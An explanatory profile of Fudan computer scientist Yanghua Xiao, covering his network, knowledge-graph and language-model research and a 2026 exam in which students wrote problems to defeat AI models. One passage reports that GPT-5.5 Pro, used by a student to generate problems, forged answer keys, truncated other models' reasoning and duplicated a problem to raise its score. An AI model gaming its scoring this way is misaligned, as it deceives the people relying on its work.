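# Yanghua Xiao: career and research at Fudan University

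## Who is Yanghua Xiao, and how did his career at Fudan develop?

Yanghua Xiao (肖仰华) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he heads the Knowledge Works Lab (知识工场). He received his doctorate from Fudan in 2009 and stayed on to teach. His early papers examined the structure of large networks. During the 2010s he turned to knowledge graphs, including the Chinese encyclopedic graph CN-DBpedia. Most of the recent titles in dblp's index of his publications, *Yanghua Xiao*, are about large language models.

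A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are particular things, called entities, such as people, cities or books, and labelled links show the relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Fudan University, located in, Shanghai". A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) say that knowledge graphs have clear meaning and are easy to inspect, but cover too limited a range of knowledge for open-ended uses. They also describe a growing interest in treating a language model as a kind of knowledge graph that holds its facts in numerical parameters instead of explicit links.

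### Posts, visits and awards

The fullest outline of Xiao's career is *肖仰華*, an undated entry in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. After his doctorate he became a lecturer at Fudan, then an associate professor, and in 2017 a professor. He also visited Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, but the entry doesn't date these visits. The Baylor visit, seemingly unusual for a database researcher, fits his genetics publications. He co-authored a 2010 paper on gene expression in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and a 2013 paper on CGAP-align, a program for aligning short DNA reads.

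Baidu Baike also lists him as head of the Knowledge Works Lab, director of the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Data Science, and director of a joint research centre for cognitive intelligence that Fudan runs with AISHU (爱数), a data-management company. He was previously deputy director of a Shanghai engineering centre for internet data.

The entry is a patchwork, so its reliability is open to question. Its opening credits him with more than 150 papers, but a lower section credits him with 30. The opening mentions an honour from 2019, so it was written that year or later. The lower section covers nothing after 2012 and looks like part of an old CV.

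Other sources support some of this. Two news reports from July 2026 call him a professor at Fudan. A master's student in the Knowledge Works Lab names him as supervisor, which is consistent with his heading the lab but does not prove it. Fudan University's *YANG Deqing 阳德青*, a colleague's staff page, lists Yang as vice director of the Shanghai Key Laboratory but does not identify the director. The evidence for Xiao's directorship and his AISHU post therefore comes only from Baidu Baike, according to which he held both at some point in or after 2019. He may have left either since. The entry does not give the lab's founding date, his earlier degrees or the name of his doctoral supervisor.

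Xiao's awards come from academia, government and industry. The China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computing, nominated his dissertation for its outstanding-dissertation award in 2010, and Fudan also gave it a prize. His later research won two second prizes in natural science from the Ministry of Education and one from the Federation. The Federation has also honoured him as a speaker, the city of Shanghai has given him talent-development funding, and he was nominated for a young scientists' award from the Shanghai branch of the ACM, an international computing society. He has also received an Alibaba Research Fellowship and partner awards from Alibaba and Huawei. The partner awards reflect close work with industry more than scientific standing, but that work is a large part of his career. According to Baidu Baike, his projects for national bodies, local government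 and firms number more than forty.

### The new college

Baidu Baike lists Xiao in Fudan's School of Computer Science (计算机科学技术学院), while reports from July 2026 describe him as a member of the 计算与智能创新学院 (literally "innovation college of computing and intelligence"). This college is new. *Fudan announces four new innovation colleges* (Fudan University, 2024) included one for "computing and intelligence", with undergraduates due to start that year. The university's newspaper listed its planned fields as the mathematical foundations of AI, the theory and technology of intelligent computing, system software, robust intelligence, and AI for scientific research ("AI for Science", in English in the original).

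In April 2025 the newspaper reported a series of five launch meetings for such colleges, which brought their number to six (Fudan University, 2025). A Fudan laboratory page lists a meeting with the same title for the computing college on 18 April, almost certainly one of the five.

The new college's official English name is probably "College of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence". Fudan University's *Exploring Fudan's English-taught AI degree* (2026) uses that name for the college where two of its computing professors work, but doesn't give the Chinese name beside it. It is less clear what happened to the older school. Fudan University's *Schools & Departments A-Z* still describes a school with three disciplines (computer science and technology, software engineering, and cybersecurity), and the laboratory page that lists the college's launch also has a 2025 item under the old school's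 name, so the two names overlapped for a while. The new college may since have absorbed the school. Xiao's change of address would fit either that or a simple transfer.

At the college he teaches a course on data mining, the extraction of patterns from large amounts of data. For its final exam in June 2026, each of 51 students wrote ten calculation problems and put them to three AI models, as 上观新闻's *4名大学生让AI考0分，复旦肖仰华：学生能力差距正被AI拉大* (2026) reports. Ten valid problems earned 60 points. Each wrong answer added 1.5 points if it came from DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2 from MiniMax M2.7 and 3 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to a maximum total of 100. Fifty students got at least one wrong answer from a model, and four wrote problems on which a model scored zero, though Claude never did. The scoring helps explain the high class average of 85.7, since a student whose ten problems all defeated the two weaker models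 would reach 95 without a single error from Claude.

Xiao's reason for the change was that the old exam tested students on exactly the sums that AI does best. High scorers could work their own problems from start to finish but low scorers often could not, and he thinks reliance on AI will widen that gap. He was more hopeful about the models, and told the reporter 陈 (2026), in *复旦大学这场“人考AI”的竞赛，谁赢了？*, that their failures on some problems were bugs that developers can find and fix.

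One student, Xie Jinshu, automated the job. He had GPT-5.5 Pro write problems, the three exam models answer them, and a script mark the answers. GPT-5.5 Pro soon took shortcuts. It forged answer keys, cut the other models' reasoning short, and copied one successful problem ten times. Xie added a reviewing step with handwritten rules, and after four days had ten sound problems, 上观新闻 reports. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed instead of doing the task better.

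### Symmetry in networks

Baidu Baike lists five papers from Xiao's first research, all published in 2008, the year before his doctorate, with him as first author. Three are about symmetry in networks, and none is about language. *Emergence of Symmetry in Complex Networks* and *Network Quotients: Structural Skeletons of Complex Systems*, two of the symmetry papers, appeared in the physics journal *Physical Review E*.

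A network has a symmetry when some of its nodes can be swapped without changing the pattern of links. For example, if a hub is linked to five outer nodes that have no other links, any reordering of those five gives the same network, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 symmetries, counting the one that moves nothing. Nodes that can trade places form a class called an orbit. In this network, the hub is one orbit and the five outer nodes are another. Merging each orbit into a single node gives the network's quotient, which here has two nodes and one link. The quotient keeps the basic structure of the original but drops the repetition, which explains the word "skeleton" in the second title.

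Xiao's next papers put the idea to practical use. One, at the EDBT database conference in 2009, used symmetry to index shortest paths. The six nodes of the hub example make 15 pairs but only two distances: 1 between the hub and any outer node, and 2 between any two outer nodes. An index based on orbits need not store all 15. A 2010 paper, with Wentao Wu as first author and Xiao second, applied symmetry to privacy. If a company publishes a social network with the names removed, someone who knows a person's pattern of contacts may still be able to identify that person. If every node shares its orbit with at least *k* − 1 others, the pattern alone leaves at least *k* candidates.

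From about 2012, Xiao's work turned to very large graphs. He gave a tutorial on managing and mining them with Bin Shao and Haixun Wang at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, and then worked with both on graphs of a billion nodes. Ordinary methods fail at that scale. A billion nodes make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so a table of the distances between them, at one byte each, would fill some 500 petabytes. A 2013 paper dealt with a distance oracle, a much smaller structure computed in advance that lets a program quickly work out or estimate any distance. A 2014 paper covered how to divide such a graph among many machines. A good division cuts few links, because every link between machines adds communication.

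### Finding a community from one node

The same concern with size lies behind *Local Search of Communities in Large Graphs*, which Wanyun Cui, Xiao, Haixun Wang and Wei Wang presented at SIGMOD in 2014. Community search starts from one person in a network and asks for the close-knit group around that person. It needs a measure of how close-knit a group is, and a common one is the minimum degree. For each member, count the links to other members, then take the lowest count. In symbols, a connected group *H* has the score

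δ(*H*) = min { deg_H(*v*) : *v* in *H* },

where deg_H(*v*) is the number of links from *v* to the rest of *H*. In a group with a score of 3, everyone knows at least three of the others. The measure is strict: a single hanger-on with one link drags the whole group down to 1.

Suppose we want to find a community that contains Ann and has a score of at least 3 in a network of a million people. Ann, Bo and Cai all know one another, and so do Di, Eve and Fay. Ann also knows Di, Bo knows Eve, and Cai knows Fay. Ann's only other contact is Gus, who knows just one other person, someone outside this group. Bo, Cai, Di, Eve and Fay know no one else.

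A global method starts with all million people and removes everyone with fewer than three links. It then recounts the links among those who remain and repeats the removal until everyone left has at least three. Ann's community is everyone still connected to her. This gives the correct answer, but it requires going through a million records to find six people. One could do the work once and store the result, but would then have to update it as friendships change.

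A local method starts from Ann and works outwards. It can reject Gus at once, because a man with two links in all cannot have three inside any group. Then it adds people one at a time:

| Group so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Ann | 0 |
| Ann, Bo | 1 |
| Ann, Bo, Cai | 2 |
| Ann, Bo, Cai, Di | 1 |
| Ann, Bo, Cai, Di, Eve | 2 |
| Ann, Bo, Cai, Di, Eve, Fay | 3 |

The search has covered seven people, including Gus. It can also rule out a better group, because a score of 4 would require all four of Ann's contacts and Gus can never qualify.

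The difficulty appears in the fourth row. Di knows only Ann among the first three, so adding her lowers the score, but the best group requires her. A program that stopped when the score first fell would return the group of three and miss the group of six. A local search therefore has to continue through worse groups to reach better ones, and it needs sound rules for when to stop. It can also lose its advantage over searching the whole network. If Ann had many well-connected acquaintances but belonged to no group with a score of 3, the search might cover much of the network before it could rule out such a group.

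This paper ranks highest of Xiao's seven on rmarcus.info's *Yanghua Xiao*, a page that ranks database research by citations and gives more weight to citations from much-cited papers. A 2013 paper on overlapping communities, by the same four researchers and Yiqi Lu, is close behind.

### Collaborators and students

Wei Wang, the most constant co-author in Xiao's early record, worked on all five papers from 2008 and on two of the three that Baidu Baike lists for 2017. Haixun Wang co-wrote at least fourteen of the papers that Baidu Baike lists between 2012 and 2017. The earliest of these are about large graphs, and the latest are about the meaning of words and questions. Hanghang Tong and Seung-won Hwang appear less often. Tong worked with Xiao mainly on networks and recommendation, and Hwang on knowledge and language, including KBQA, a system that answers questions from a knowledge base. On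 many of these papers, someone else is the first author and Xiao's name has an asterisk, which usually marks the corresponding author. Wanyun Cui, for instance, is listed first on both community-search papers and on KBQA.

Some of these first authors may well have been Xiao's doctoral students, but a shared paper does not show it. One clear case of supervision is Keyi Wang, a master's student whose personal page describes research under Xiao in the Knowledge Works Lab. Jiaqing Liang, first author of two papers with Xiao in 2017, is among his most frequent co-authors in dblp for 2024 and 2025, as are Zhixu Li, Jiangjie Chen, Qianyu He and Yuyan Chen. These five are safest described as collaborators.

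Deqing Yang is the vice director of the Shanghai Key Laboratory. Yang was already publishing with Xiao in 2012 and finished a doctorate at Fudan in 2013, but the university does not name the supervisor. In 2019, Yang and Xiao published the book *Knowledge Graph, Concepts and Techniques* with other colleagues.

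## What did his lab build with knowledge graphs?

In the mid-2010s most large knowledge graphs were in English, including the well-known DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia. *CN-DBpedia* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Chinese counterpart designed to address two problems. Building a graph took a lot of human work, because experts had to design an ontology (the scheme of types and relations that the facts must fit) and label examples to train the extraction software. Finished graphs also went out of date because their makers rarely refreshed them. The team saved work by reusing an existing ontology and training a model to extract facts. To keep the graph current, they identified the pages most likely to have changed. Bo Xu was the first of the paper's seven authors and Xiao the last.

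### From an encyclopedia page to triples

Bo Xu argued in lecture slides from August 2017 that encyclopedias are a convenient source of facts because each page describes one entity, the pages share a layout, and the quality is fairly high. Xu classed CN-DBpedia, which drew mainly on Baidu Baike, among graphs built from a single encyclopedia. However, *CN-Probase* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the lab's taxonomy, also lists Hudong Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia as sources for CN-DBpedia.

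Suppose Baidu Baike has a page on Gao Lin, an invented novelist. Its infobox has three lines:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| 老婆 (a colloquial word for "wife") | Shen Fang |
| Born | 1975 (Year of the Rabbit), 3 March |
| Notable works | River Lamps, Winter Ferry |

Each line is already close to a triple, but it needs cleaning. Other pages use the more formal 妻子 for "wife", so the program merges the two labels. It finds such pairs using similar spellings, outside knowledge bases and manual entries. It rejects a pair if both labels occur on the same page, since that suggests they mean different things. It also standardizes the date and drops the zodiac year.

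The last line names two books, so the program tries splitting it at the comma. A split earns 1 point for every part that is a known entity and loses 1 for every part that is not. Leaving the value whole scores 1.1. If both novels are known entities, the split scores 2, so the program separates them. The rule also keeps many titles that contain a comma whole. In *Salt, Smoke and Rain*, "Salt" is a known entity but "Smoke and Rain" is not, so the split scores 0 and the title stays whole. But the program would wrongly split the title *Salt, Smoke*, because "Salt" and "Smoke" are both known entities.

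The infobox gives no birthplace, but the text below it begins "Gao Lin was born in Suzhou". The system has a separate extractor for each attribute, which labels each word in a sentence 1 if it is part of the value and 0 if it is not. The birthplace extractor labels only "Suzhou" 1. Experts had to choose the clues for older extractors, but a neural network learns them from examples.

Gao also needs a type from DBpedia's ontology. To avoid labelling thousands of pages by hand, the group linked Chinese entities to their English counterparts and copied the English types across. Some of these types were wrong, because of bad links or mistakes in DBpedia. The group therefore split the data into parts, trained classifiers on all but one, and used them to look for errors in the part left out. A classifier trained on the cleaned data can then assign a type to someone like Gao, who has no English page,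 from his attributes and tags. The result is six triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Lin | wife | Shen Fang |
| Gao Lin | date of birth | 1975-03-03 |
| Gao Lin | notable work | River Lamps |
| Gao Lin | notable work | Winter Ferry |
| Gao Lin | place of birth | Suzhou |
| Gao Lin | type | Writer |

These steps tidy the page's content but do not check its accuracy, so if an editor typed 1957 instead of 1975, the graph would contain 1957 too.

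### Choosing which pages to refresh

Baidu Baike had no public log of recent changes, and crawling a whole encyclopedia of that size would take one machine over a month. In *How to Keep a Knowledge Base Synchronized with Its Encyclopedia Source* (2017), Liang, Zhang and Xiao limited their system to 1,000 page visits a day so that the site would not ban it.

Each round starts with names from news headlines, popular searches and forum topics. The system refreshes those pages and then follows their links, because news about one entity often changes the facts about another. If Gao won a prize, his page would come first and then perhaps those of his novels. Linked entities that are missing from the graph go to the front of the queue. The rest go in order of how many edits they have probably had since the last visit:

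E[*u*(*x*)] = *P*(*x*) × (*t*_now − *t*_s(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the predicted number of edits per week to page *x*, and the bracket is the number of weeks since the last visit. A page with two edits a week and a three-week-old copy scores 6. It goes ahead of a page with one edit every ten weeks and a year-old copy, which scores 5.2.

The prediction uses eight features, including a page's age, length, links, views and past edits. In a one-month test from 16 December 2016, 19 of the preferred model's 20 top-ranked pages changed. Ranking by past edits alone got 17 right, and a random order got 8. When the group ran the system on CN-DBpedia, it found a newer version of the page on 687 of 1,000 visits.

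That is a good result per visit, but it is weak evidence of how up to date the whole graph was. In the same study, only 3 of 86 randomly chosen entities had changed in the past month. In a graph of 16 million entities, that rate would mean over half a million changed pages a month, compared with about 30,000 visits. The sample is tiny and many edits are trivial, but the study's conclusion that such a system can keep most of the graph up to date looks too strong. The system is better at keeping up with people and things in the news.

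### Size, use and a second version

The July 2015 release of CN-DBpedia had over 9 million entities and 67 million relations. A copy from 20 May 2017 had 15,990,349 entities and about 132 million triples. By August 2017, the graph had over 16 million entities and 210 million relations, according to Bo Xu's slides. These totals are not strictly comparable. For instance, the 2015 figure includes page summaries and tags, which the May 2017 figure seems to leave out.

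Xu and colleagues cited 164 million calls to the graph's online services as evidence of success, and the slides put the total at 350 million by August 2017. Both figures come from the lab and count requests rather than users, so a single company's program could account for millions. Outside the lab, Ren, Yu and Wan, at a language-technology laboratory in Lanzhou, used CN-DBpedia in a system for extracting Chinese place names from the web.

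Many facts were still missing, because an infobox holds only what its editors chose to enter. In *CN-DBpedia2*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2019) extracted more facts from the descriptive text of each page and used crowdsourcing to check them before adding them to the graph. For example, if Gao's page mentions that his father was born in Wuxi, an extractor might record Wuxi as Gao's own birthplace, a mistake that a human reader would catch at once. These checks bring back some of the human labour that the first version was meant to save.

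### CN-Probase, a Chinese taxonomy

Jindong Chen and colleagues built CN-Probase from CN-DBpedia's data by generating many candidate "is a" relations and then removing the bad ones. A large part of the work was separating real "is a" relations from loose associations. For example, Gao's page might carry the tags "person" and "writer", which describe what he is, and "literature", which is only associated with him.

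The candidates came from four parts of a page:

- **Brackets after the title.** These often hold a description, such as "Ant Financial chief strategy officer". The program measures which neighbouring words occur together more often than chance would predict, and uses this to separate the job from the company. Brackets gave nearly 2 million relations, 96.2% of them correct.
- **The summary.** A neural network learned to generate a concept from the summary, using over 300,000 examples that the bracket relations supplied.
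- **The infobox.** Some attributes, such as "occupation", imply an "is a" relation. The program found 341 possible ones, and the authors kept 12 by hand.
- **Tags.** The program took these as they stood.

A candidate then had to pass three filters. One checked for incompatible concepts. "Person" and "book" share no entities, so if something appeared to be both, the program dropped the concept whose usual attributes fit it less well. Another removed relations in which the concept was really a name, as in "iPhone is an America". The last applied language rules, including a list of 184 topic words, such as "politics", that could not serve as concepts.

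The result had 15 million entities, about 270,000 concepts and 32.9 million relations. To compare it with other Chinese taxonomies, the authors checked a random sample of 2,000 relations by hand, spread across the taxonomies:

| Taxonomy | "Is a" relations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese WikiTaxonomy | 1.3 million | 97.6% |
| Bigcilin | 10 million | 90.0% |
| Machine translation of the English Probase | 1.8 million | 54.5% |
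| CN-Probase | 32.9 million | 95.0% |

The poor score for translation is good evidence that Chinese needed its own taxonomy. CN-Probase's 95% precision is impressive at that size, though it still implies about 1.6 million wrong relations. Its coverage of 91.68% of 23,472 test questions is less convincing, because a question counted as covered if it contained a single known entity or concept, which is far less than understanding the question requires.

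### Why "is a" relations do not always chain

*On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies* (2017), by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, examines when "is a" relations can be chained together in Probase, an English taxonomy built from web pages. A program can use such chains to fill gaps in a taxonomy. For example, if Einstein is a physicist and a physicist is a scientist, then Einstein is a scientist. But the same reasoning can produce errors, because Einstein is a scientist and "scientist" is a profession, yet Einstein is not a profession.

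The authors doubted that the problem could be solved for millions of concepts by separating the senses of each word, such as "scientist" the person and "scientist" the profession. This approach also fails when a word's senses have no clear boundary. A car seat is a chair and a chair is furniture, but a car seat is not furniture, and it is hard to say where one sense of "chair" stops.

They trained a classifier instead. For a chain from *a* through *b* to *c*, one of its most useful clues was the share of things under *b* that the taxonomy also lists under *c*:

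sibr = |hypo(*b*) ∩ hypo(*c*)| / |hypo(*b*)|,

where hypo(*b*) is the set of things that "are a" *b*. If almost every physicist in the taxonomy also appears as a scientist, Newton probably belongs there too. This clue cannot settle every case, because it ignores *a*. "Physicist" is a scientist and a profession, while Newton is a scientist but not a profession, and both chains get the same value. Another clue separates them by comparing *c* with the concepts already known to apply to both *a* and *b*. It gives 0.545 for "physicist" and 0.140 for Newton. The classifier also counts the senses of *b*, since an ambiguous middle word makes a chain less reliable.

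The group took about 19,000 examples for training and testing from WordNet, a hand-built English dictionary that does separate senses. The best classifier was right on 91.9% of them. The group then added 3.86 million relations to Probase, using a version that combined several chains for each pair. In a sample of 200, 92.5% were correct, which suggests that nearly 300,000 of the added relations are wrong.

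In a companion paper, *Graph-Based Wrong IsA Relation Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy* (2017), Liang, Xiao and colleagues dealt with errors already in Probase. For example, Probase recorded that "exciting city" is a Paris, because someone had typed "make Paris such as exciting city" and the extraction program looks for the phrase "such as". Probase also recorded that Paris is an exciting city, so the two relations formed a loop. The researchers found an error in 97% of the two-term loops they sampled, compared with 15% of randomly chosen two-term groups.

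The next problem is which link to cut. A relation that turns up in many sentences is more likely to be right, but about 7 million relations in Probase turned up only once. For these the authors used the fact that a general concept usually has more things under it than a specific one. They multiplied each relation's frequency by

log(1 + hypo(*Y*) / hypo(*X*)),

where hypo now stands for the number of things under a term, and the relation is "*X* is a *Y*". "Juice is a tomato" gets 0.34 and "tomato is a traditional food" gets 1.85, so the juice relation is the more suspect. The most precise method used these weights to arrange terms in levels from specific to general, and removed links that ran the wrong way and still formed part of a loop. It cut about 74,000 relations, and 91.3% of a sample of 300 were indeed wrong.

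The pruning was careful, but it removed only a small share of the errors. In a sample of relations seen only once, 22% were wrong, which would mean around 1.5 million errors among all such relations. Most errors never form a loop, so this method cannot find them. Some loops also contain only correct relations. For example, Word is a piece of software, and "software" is a word.

### KBQA: answering questions from a knowledge graph

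*KBQA* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph by matching the whole question rather than single words or phrases. Given "How many people are there in Honolulu?", the system replaces "Honolulu" with its category to get the template "How many people are there in $city?", then looks up which relation the template corresponds to, in this case population. Matching single words would fail because the question never uses the word "population". A program can't treat "how many people" as a synonym for it either, since "How many people visit New York each year?" asks for something else.

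The system learned the templates from 41 million question-and-answer pairs on Yahoo! Answers. If someone had replied "It's 390K" to the Honolulu question, the system searched its knowledge graph for a relation linking Honolulu to 390K and found "population". One match could be a coincidence, but if most questions with the same template lead to "population", the template probably means that. The system learned 27 million templates for 2,782 relations this way. Some relations are paths of several links, such as the path from a person to a marriage to the spouse's name. With these it can break "When was Barack Obama's wife born?" into two simpler questions.

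To choose an answer *v* to a question *q*, the system adds up the probabilities of every route to it:

score(*v*) = Σ *P*(*e*|*q*) × *P*(*t*|*q*,*e*) × *P*(*p*|*t*) × *P*(*v*|*e*,*p*).

Here *e* is the entity, *t* the template and *p* the relation. Suppose Honolulu is the only entity, and the right category is "city" with probability 0.8 and "place" with probability 0.2. If the "city" template means population with probability 0.9 and the "place" template does with probability 0.7, then the answer 390K scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

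On QALD, a series of public tests for such systems, KBQA rarely gave a wrong answer but often gave none. These are its results with DBpedia, beside a strong rival on each test:

| Test | System | Questions answered | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-3 (99 questions) | KBQA | 26 | 25 |
| | gAnswer | 76 | 32 |
| QALD-5 (50 questions) | KBQA | 8 | 8 |
| | Xser | 42 | 26 |

Cui and colleagues wrote that KBQA beat all other leading systems on effectiveness. This is true of precision, but several rivals answered more questions correctly. Much of that gap arose because KBQA handled only questions about a single property of an entity, which made up just 41 of the QALD-3 questions and 12 of the QALD-5 questions. Even on those, it answered only about two thirds correctly, failing on rare wordings such as "In which military conflicts did Lawrence of Arabia participate?" The huge number of templates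 also makes the system look better than it is. The 100 most common were all correct, but only 67 of 100 chosen at random from those seen more than once were.

KBQA was most useful as the first stage of a larger system. A combined system that sent the questions KBQA could not answer to a rival, CASIA, answered 38% of QALD-3 questions correctly, compared with 29% for CASIA alone. KBQA took 79 milliseconds per question, while gAnswer took 990.

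All of this work was in English and used DBpedia, Freebase and a commercial graph that the authors could not name. For Chinese, the lab built a question-answering demonstration called 小Cui on top of CN-DBpedia. It also built a "super captcha" that used a reading-comprehension test to tell people from machines, on the now outdated reasoning that machines were still poor at language.

### Industrial use and the resources in 2026

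CN-Probase ran on Alibaba's cloud, and its public interfaces received 82 million calls between March and September 2018, by the lab's own count. Two of the 2017 papers list Xiaoi Research, part of a Shanghai chatbot company, as one of Xiao's affiliations, and a Xiaoi employee co-wrote the paper on chaining. Jiaqing Liang was also affiliated with another firm, Shuyan Technology.

In August 2026, the lab's home page at Fudan University still listed CN-DBpedia and CN-Probase, along with newer products, including a language model that uses CN-DBpedia to avoid making up facts. It is less clear whether anyone still maintains the data. The page lists over 17 million entities for CN-Probase, up from 15 million in the original paper, but its 270,000 concepts and 33 million relations have barely changed, so the taxonomy has probably grown little since 2018.

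## How did his group move to large language models?

By 2024, language models had become the main subject of Xiao's group. Of the 42 conference papers that dblp lists for him that year, 23 mention language models in their titles and only one mentions a knowledge graph. The true share is higher because some papers about language models don't have the term in their titles. *Xiezhi*, for example, tests how much language models know about academic subjects, but its title mentions only "domain knowledge evaluation".

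The group was working on language models by mid-2023 at the latest, because several of its 2024 papers appeared at AAAI, an AI conference that met in February and took submissions the previous August. The papers on CN-Probase and the second version of CN-DBpedia date from 2019, so the change of emphasis probably came between 2019 and 2023. In his press interviews of July 2026, Xiao talked about teaching and did not explain the change.

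The move also changed the work of a large group more than it changed Xiao's own writing. Xiao is the last author of 26 of the 42 papers and the first author of none. In computer science, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher. Yuyan Chen was first author of seven, on subjects including jokes, memes and empathy.

### What continued from the earlier work

The group's knowledge-graph research continued on a smaller scale, and much of it took on a new purpose. Three of Xiao's 2024 conference and journal papers have "knowledge graph" in the title, and all three are about multimodal graphs, which connect facts or entities to images and other media. One is a survey of how to build and use them, and another is about graphs of physical scenes for robots and other embodied AI.

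Other papers used stores of knowledge to improve language models. *ANALOGYKB* did this for reasoning by analogy, and *IdiomKB* for translating idioms, which often make no sense when translated word for word. *Chain-of-Knowledge*, a preprint from July 2024, trained models on knowledge graphs to teach them to reason. For example, a graph with the triples "Gao Lin, place of birth, Suzhou" and "Suzhou, located in, Jiangsu" could supply an exercise whose answer is that Gao was born in Jiangsu.

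Language models also helped with knowledge graph work. The group used them to extract triples from text, the central job in building CN-DBpedia. A 2024 paper describes using several models together because a single large model tended to miss triples. Two papers from early 2025 deal with turning an ordinary question into a database query, which is close to what KBQA did with templates.

The group also continued its work on large networks. Two papers at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, are about local methods for calculations on graphs, the same approach the group used for community search in 2014.

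The shift had gone further by early 2025. None of the 16 papers and preprints dblp had listed for that year by the spring has "knowledge" in its title. One of them is about reward hacking, the problem that Xie Jinshu ran into with GPT-5.5 Pro.

### CuteGPT

The lab also made its own language model, CuteGPT. A version called *kw-cutegpt-13b-ift* can be downloaded from the account XuYipei. The "kw" matches the initials of Knowledge Works, and the account presumably belongs to Yipei Xu, first author of a 2024 paper with Xiao about training language models on text from many sources.

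In the model's name, "13b" means 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 26 gigabytes, so the model can run on one powerful graphics card. "ift" probably stands for instruction fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that can already continue a text and train it further on examples of requests and good replies. Users can load the model with Transformers, a standard open-source library.

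CuteGPT probably no longer matters much to the group's research. When the lab tested its own agent in 2026, it ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic. The language model on the lab's home page that draws on CN-DBpedia may derive from CuteGPT or be a separate product.

### Following instructions and playing characters

Much of the group's research tests what language models can do and then tries to improve it, as in its work on complicated instructions. Suppose someone asks for an invitation that is under 80 words, sounds formal, gives the date twice and does not mention money. A model may write a good invitation but break one of these conditions.

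A paper at AAAI 2024 examined whether models could understand such instructions at all, and another later that year was about improving their ability to do so. Two preprints from early 2025 covered narrower problems. One was about soft constraints, which are usually those a program cannot check by counting, such as "sounds formal". The other examined whether the order of the conditions changes how well a model follows them. It should not, since the four conditions above describe the same invitation in any order. Xiao co-wrote all four papers with Jiaqing Liang and Qianyu He, who was the first author of the two from 2024.

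A second series of papers is about models that play characters. *InCharacter* (2024) used psychological interviews to test whether a model showed the personality of the character it was playing. Another paper tested whether a model would make the same decisions as its character, which is harder because a model can copy a character's way of speaking without copying the character's judgement. *CoSER* (February 2025) deals with established characters. Xintao Wang co-wrote all three papers and was first author of *InCharacter* and *CoSER*. Xiao is listed second to last among the twelve authors on *CoSER*, so it would be wrong to treat it as mainly his.

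Zhouhong Gu was first author of *Xiezhi* and of two papers that show the range of the group's interests. Xiao was last author of all three. *Agent Group Chat* (2024) put several simulated characters into one conversation to study the group behavior that emerged. *GAPO* (2025) applied adversarial training to prompts, the text people give a model. In adversarial training, one model produces examples while another learns to tell good ones from bad, and the competition improves both.

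### GenericAgent

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as opening web pages or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. By 2024, the group had published on agents for travel planning, web scraping and address correction. In April 2026 it released a general agent, described in *GenericAgent* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2026). *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) lists eighteen authors for that paper in its references, with Jiaqing Liang first and Xiao last, and they include Xiao's master's student Keyi Wang.

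The paper calls the agent "self-evolving", though the language model itself does not have to change. The agent first does a task by trial and error. It then condenses what it learned into a written procedure, without the false starts, and can follow that procedure when a similar task comes up.

The aim is to use fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that its owner usually charges for. False starts are expensive because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, then *n* steps require the model to read about

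*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to find something on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens. It reads 210,000 in all. If 12 of those steps were mistakes, a procedure that avoids them leaves 8 steps and 36,000 tokens. Even if the procedure is 500 tokens long and the agent rereads it every time, the total is only 40,000. The number of steps has fallen by 60% and the reading by 81%.

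To test this, the authors compared GenericAgent with OpenClaw, another agent. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a difference in results could not come from the language model. In one part of the study, GenericAgent did nine rounds of research tasks on GitHub, with a new task each time, while the authors tracked how many tokens it used. New tasks matter because an agent that repeated the same one could reuse its old answer.

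The design is sensible, but the main measure is the number of tokens used. That number means little without a check on whether the work was done well, because an agent that gave up early would also use few tokens. The tasks were also similar in structure, which is where a written procedure helps most, so savings on them would be a poor guide to how the agent handles unfamiliar work.

### The 2026 examination

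Xiao used GenericAgent throughout his data-mining course in spring 2026. It could control a browser, read files on a student's computer and help analyse data. 上观新闻 reports that, with this help, practical exercises increased from one or two a term to nine. Xiao also told students to take unclear ideas to an AI before bringing them to class. More class time now goes to judging whether results are right.

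The final examination followed the same approach: students tried to write problems that three AI models would get wrong. 潇湘晨报's *复旦学生出题仅1人没考倒AI，50人考倒AI有4人让AI得0分* (2026) names Fudan as the source of the published results. The median mark was 88 and the mean was 85.7, so a few low marks probably pulled the mean down.

Students found several ways to defeat the models. Many of the highest-scoring problems were long calculations, some requiring an answer correct to four decimal places. One student included enough data to nearly fill the models' input limit, and said that the models could not use tools to calculate. Long problems are hard in those conditions because the small chance of error at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve a 10-step problem about 90% of the time, but a 200-step problem only about 13% of the time.

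Other problems were traps. An economics student wrote ten multiple-choice questions that lacked a necessary fact, so the right answer was always "none of the above". A journalism student wrote a problem about whether a pattern in data is interesting. The answer depends on two quantities, but the problem led the models to look at only one. For example, if 75% of tea buyers and 80% of all customers buy coffee, tea buyers are slightly less likely than average to buy it, though the two seem to go together if you look only at the 75%.

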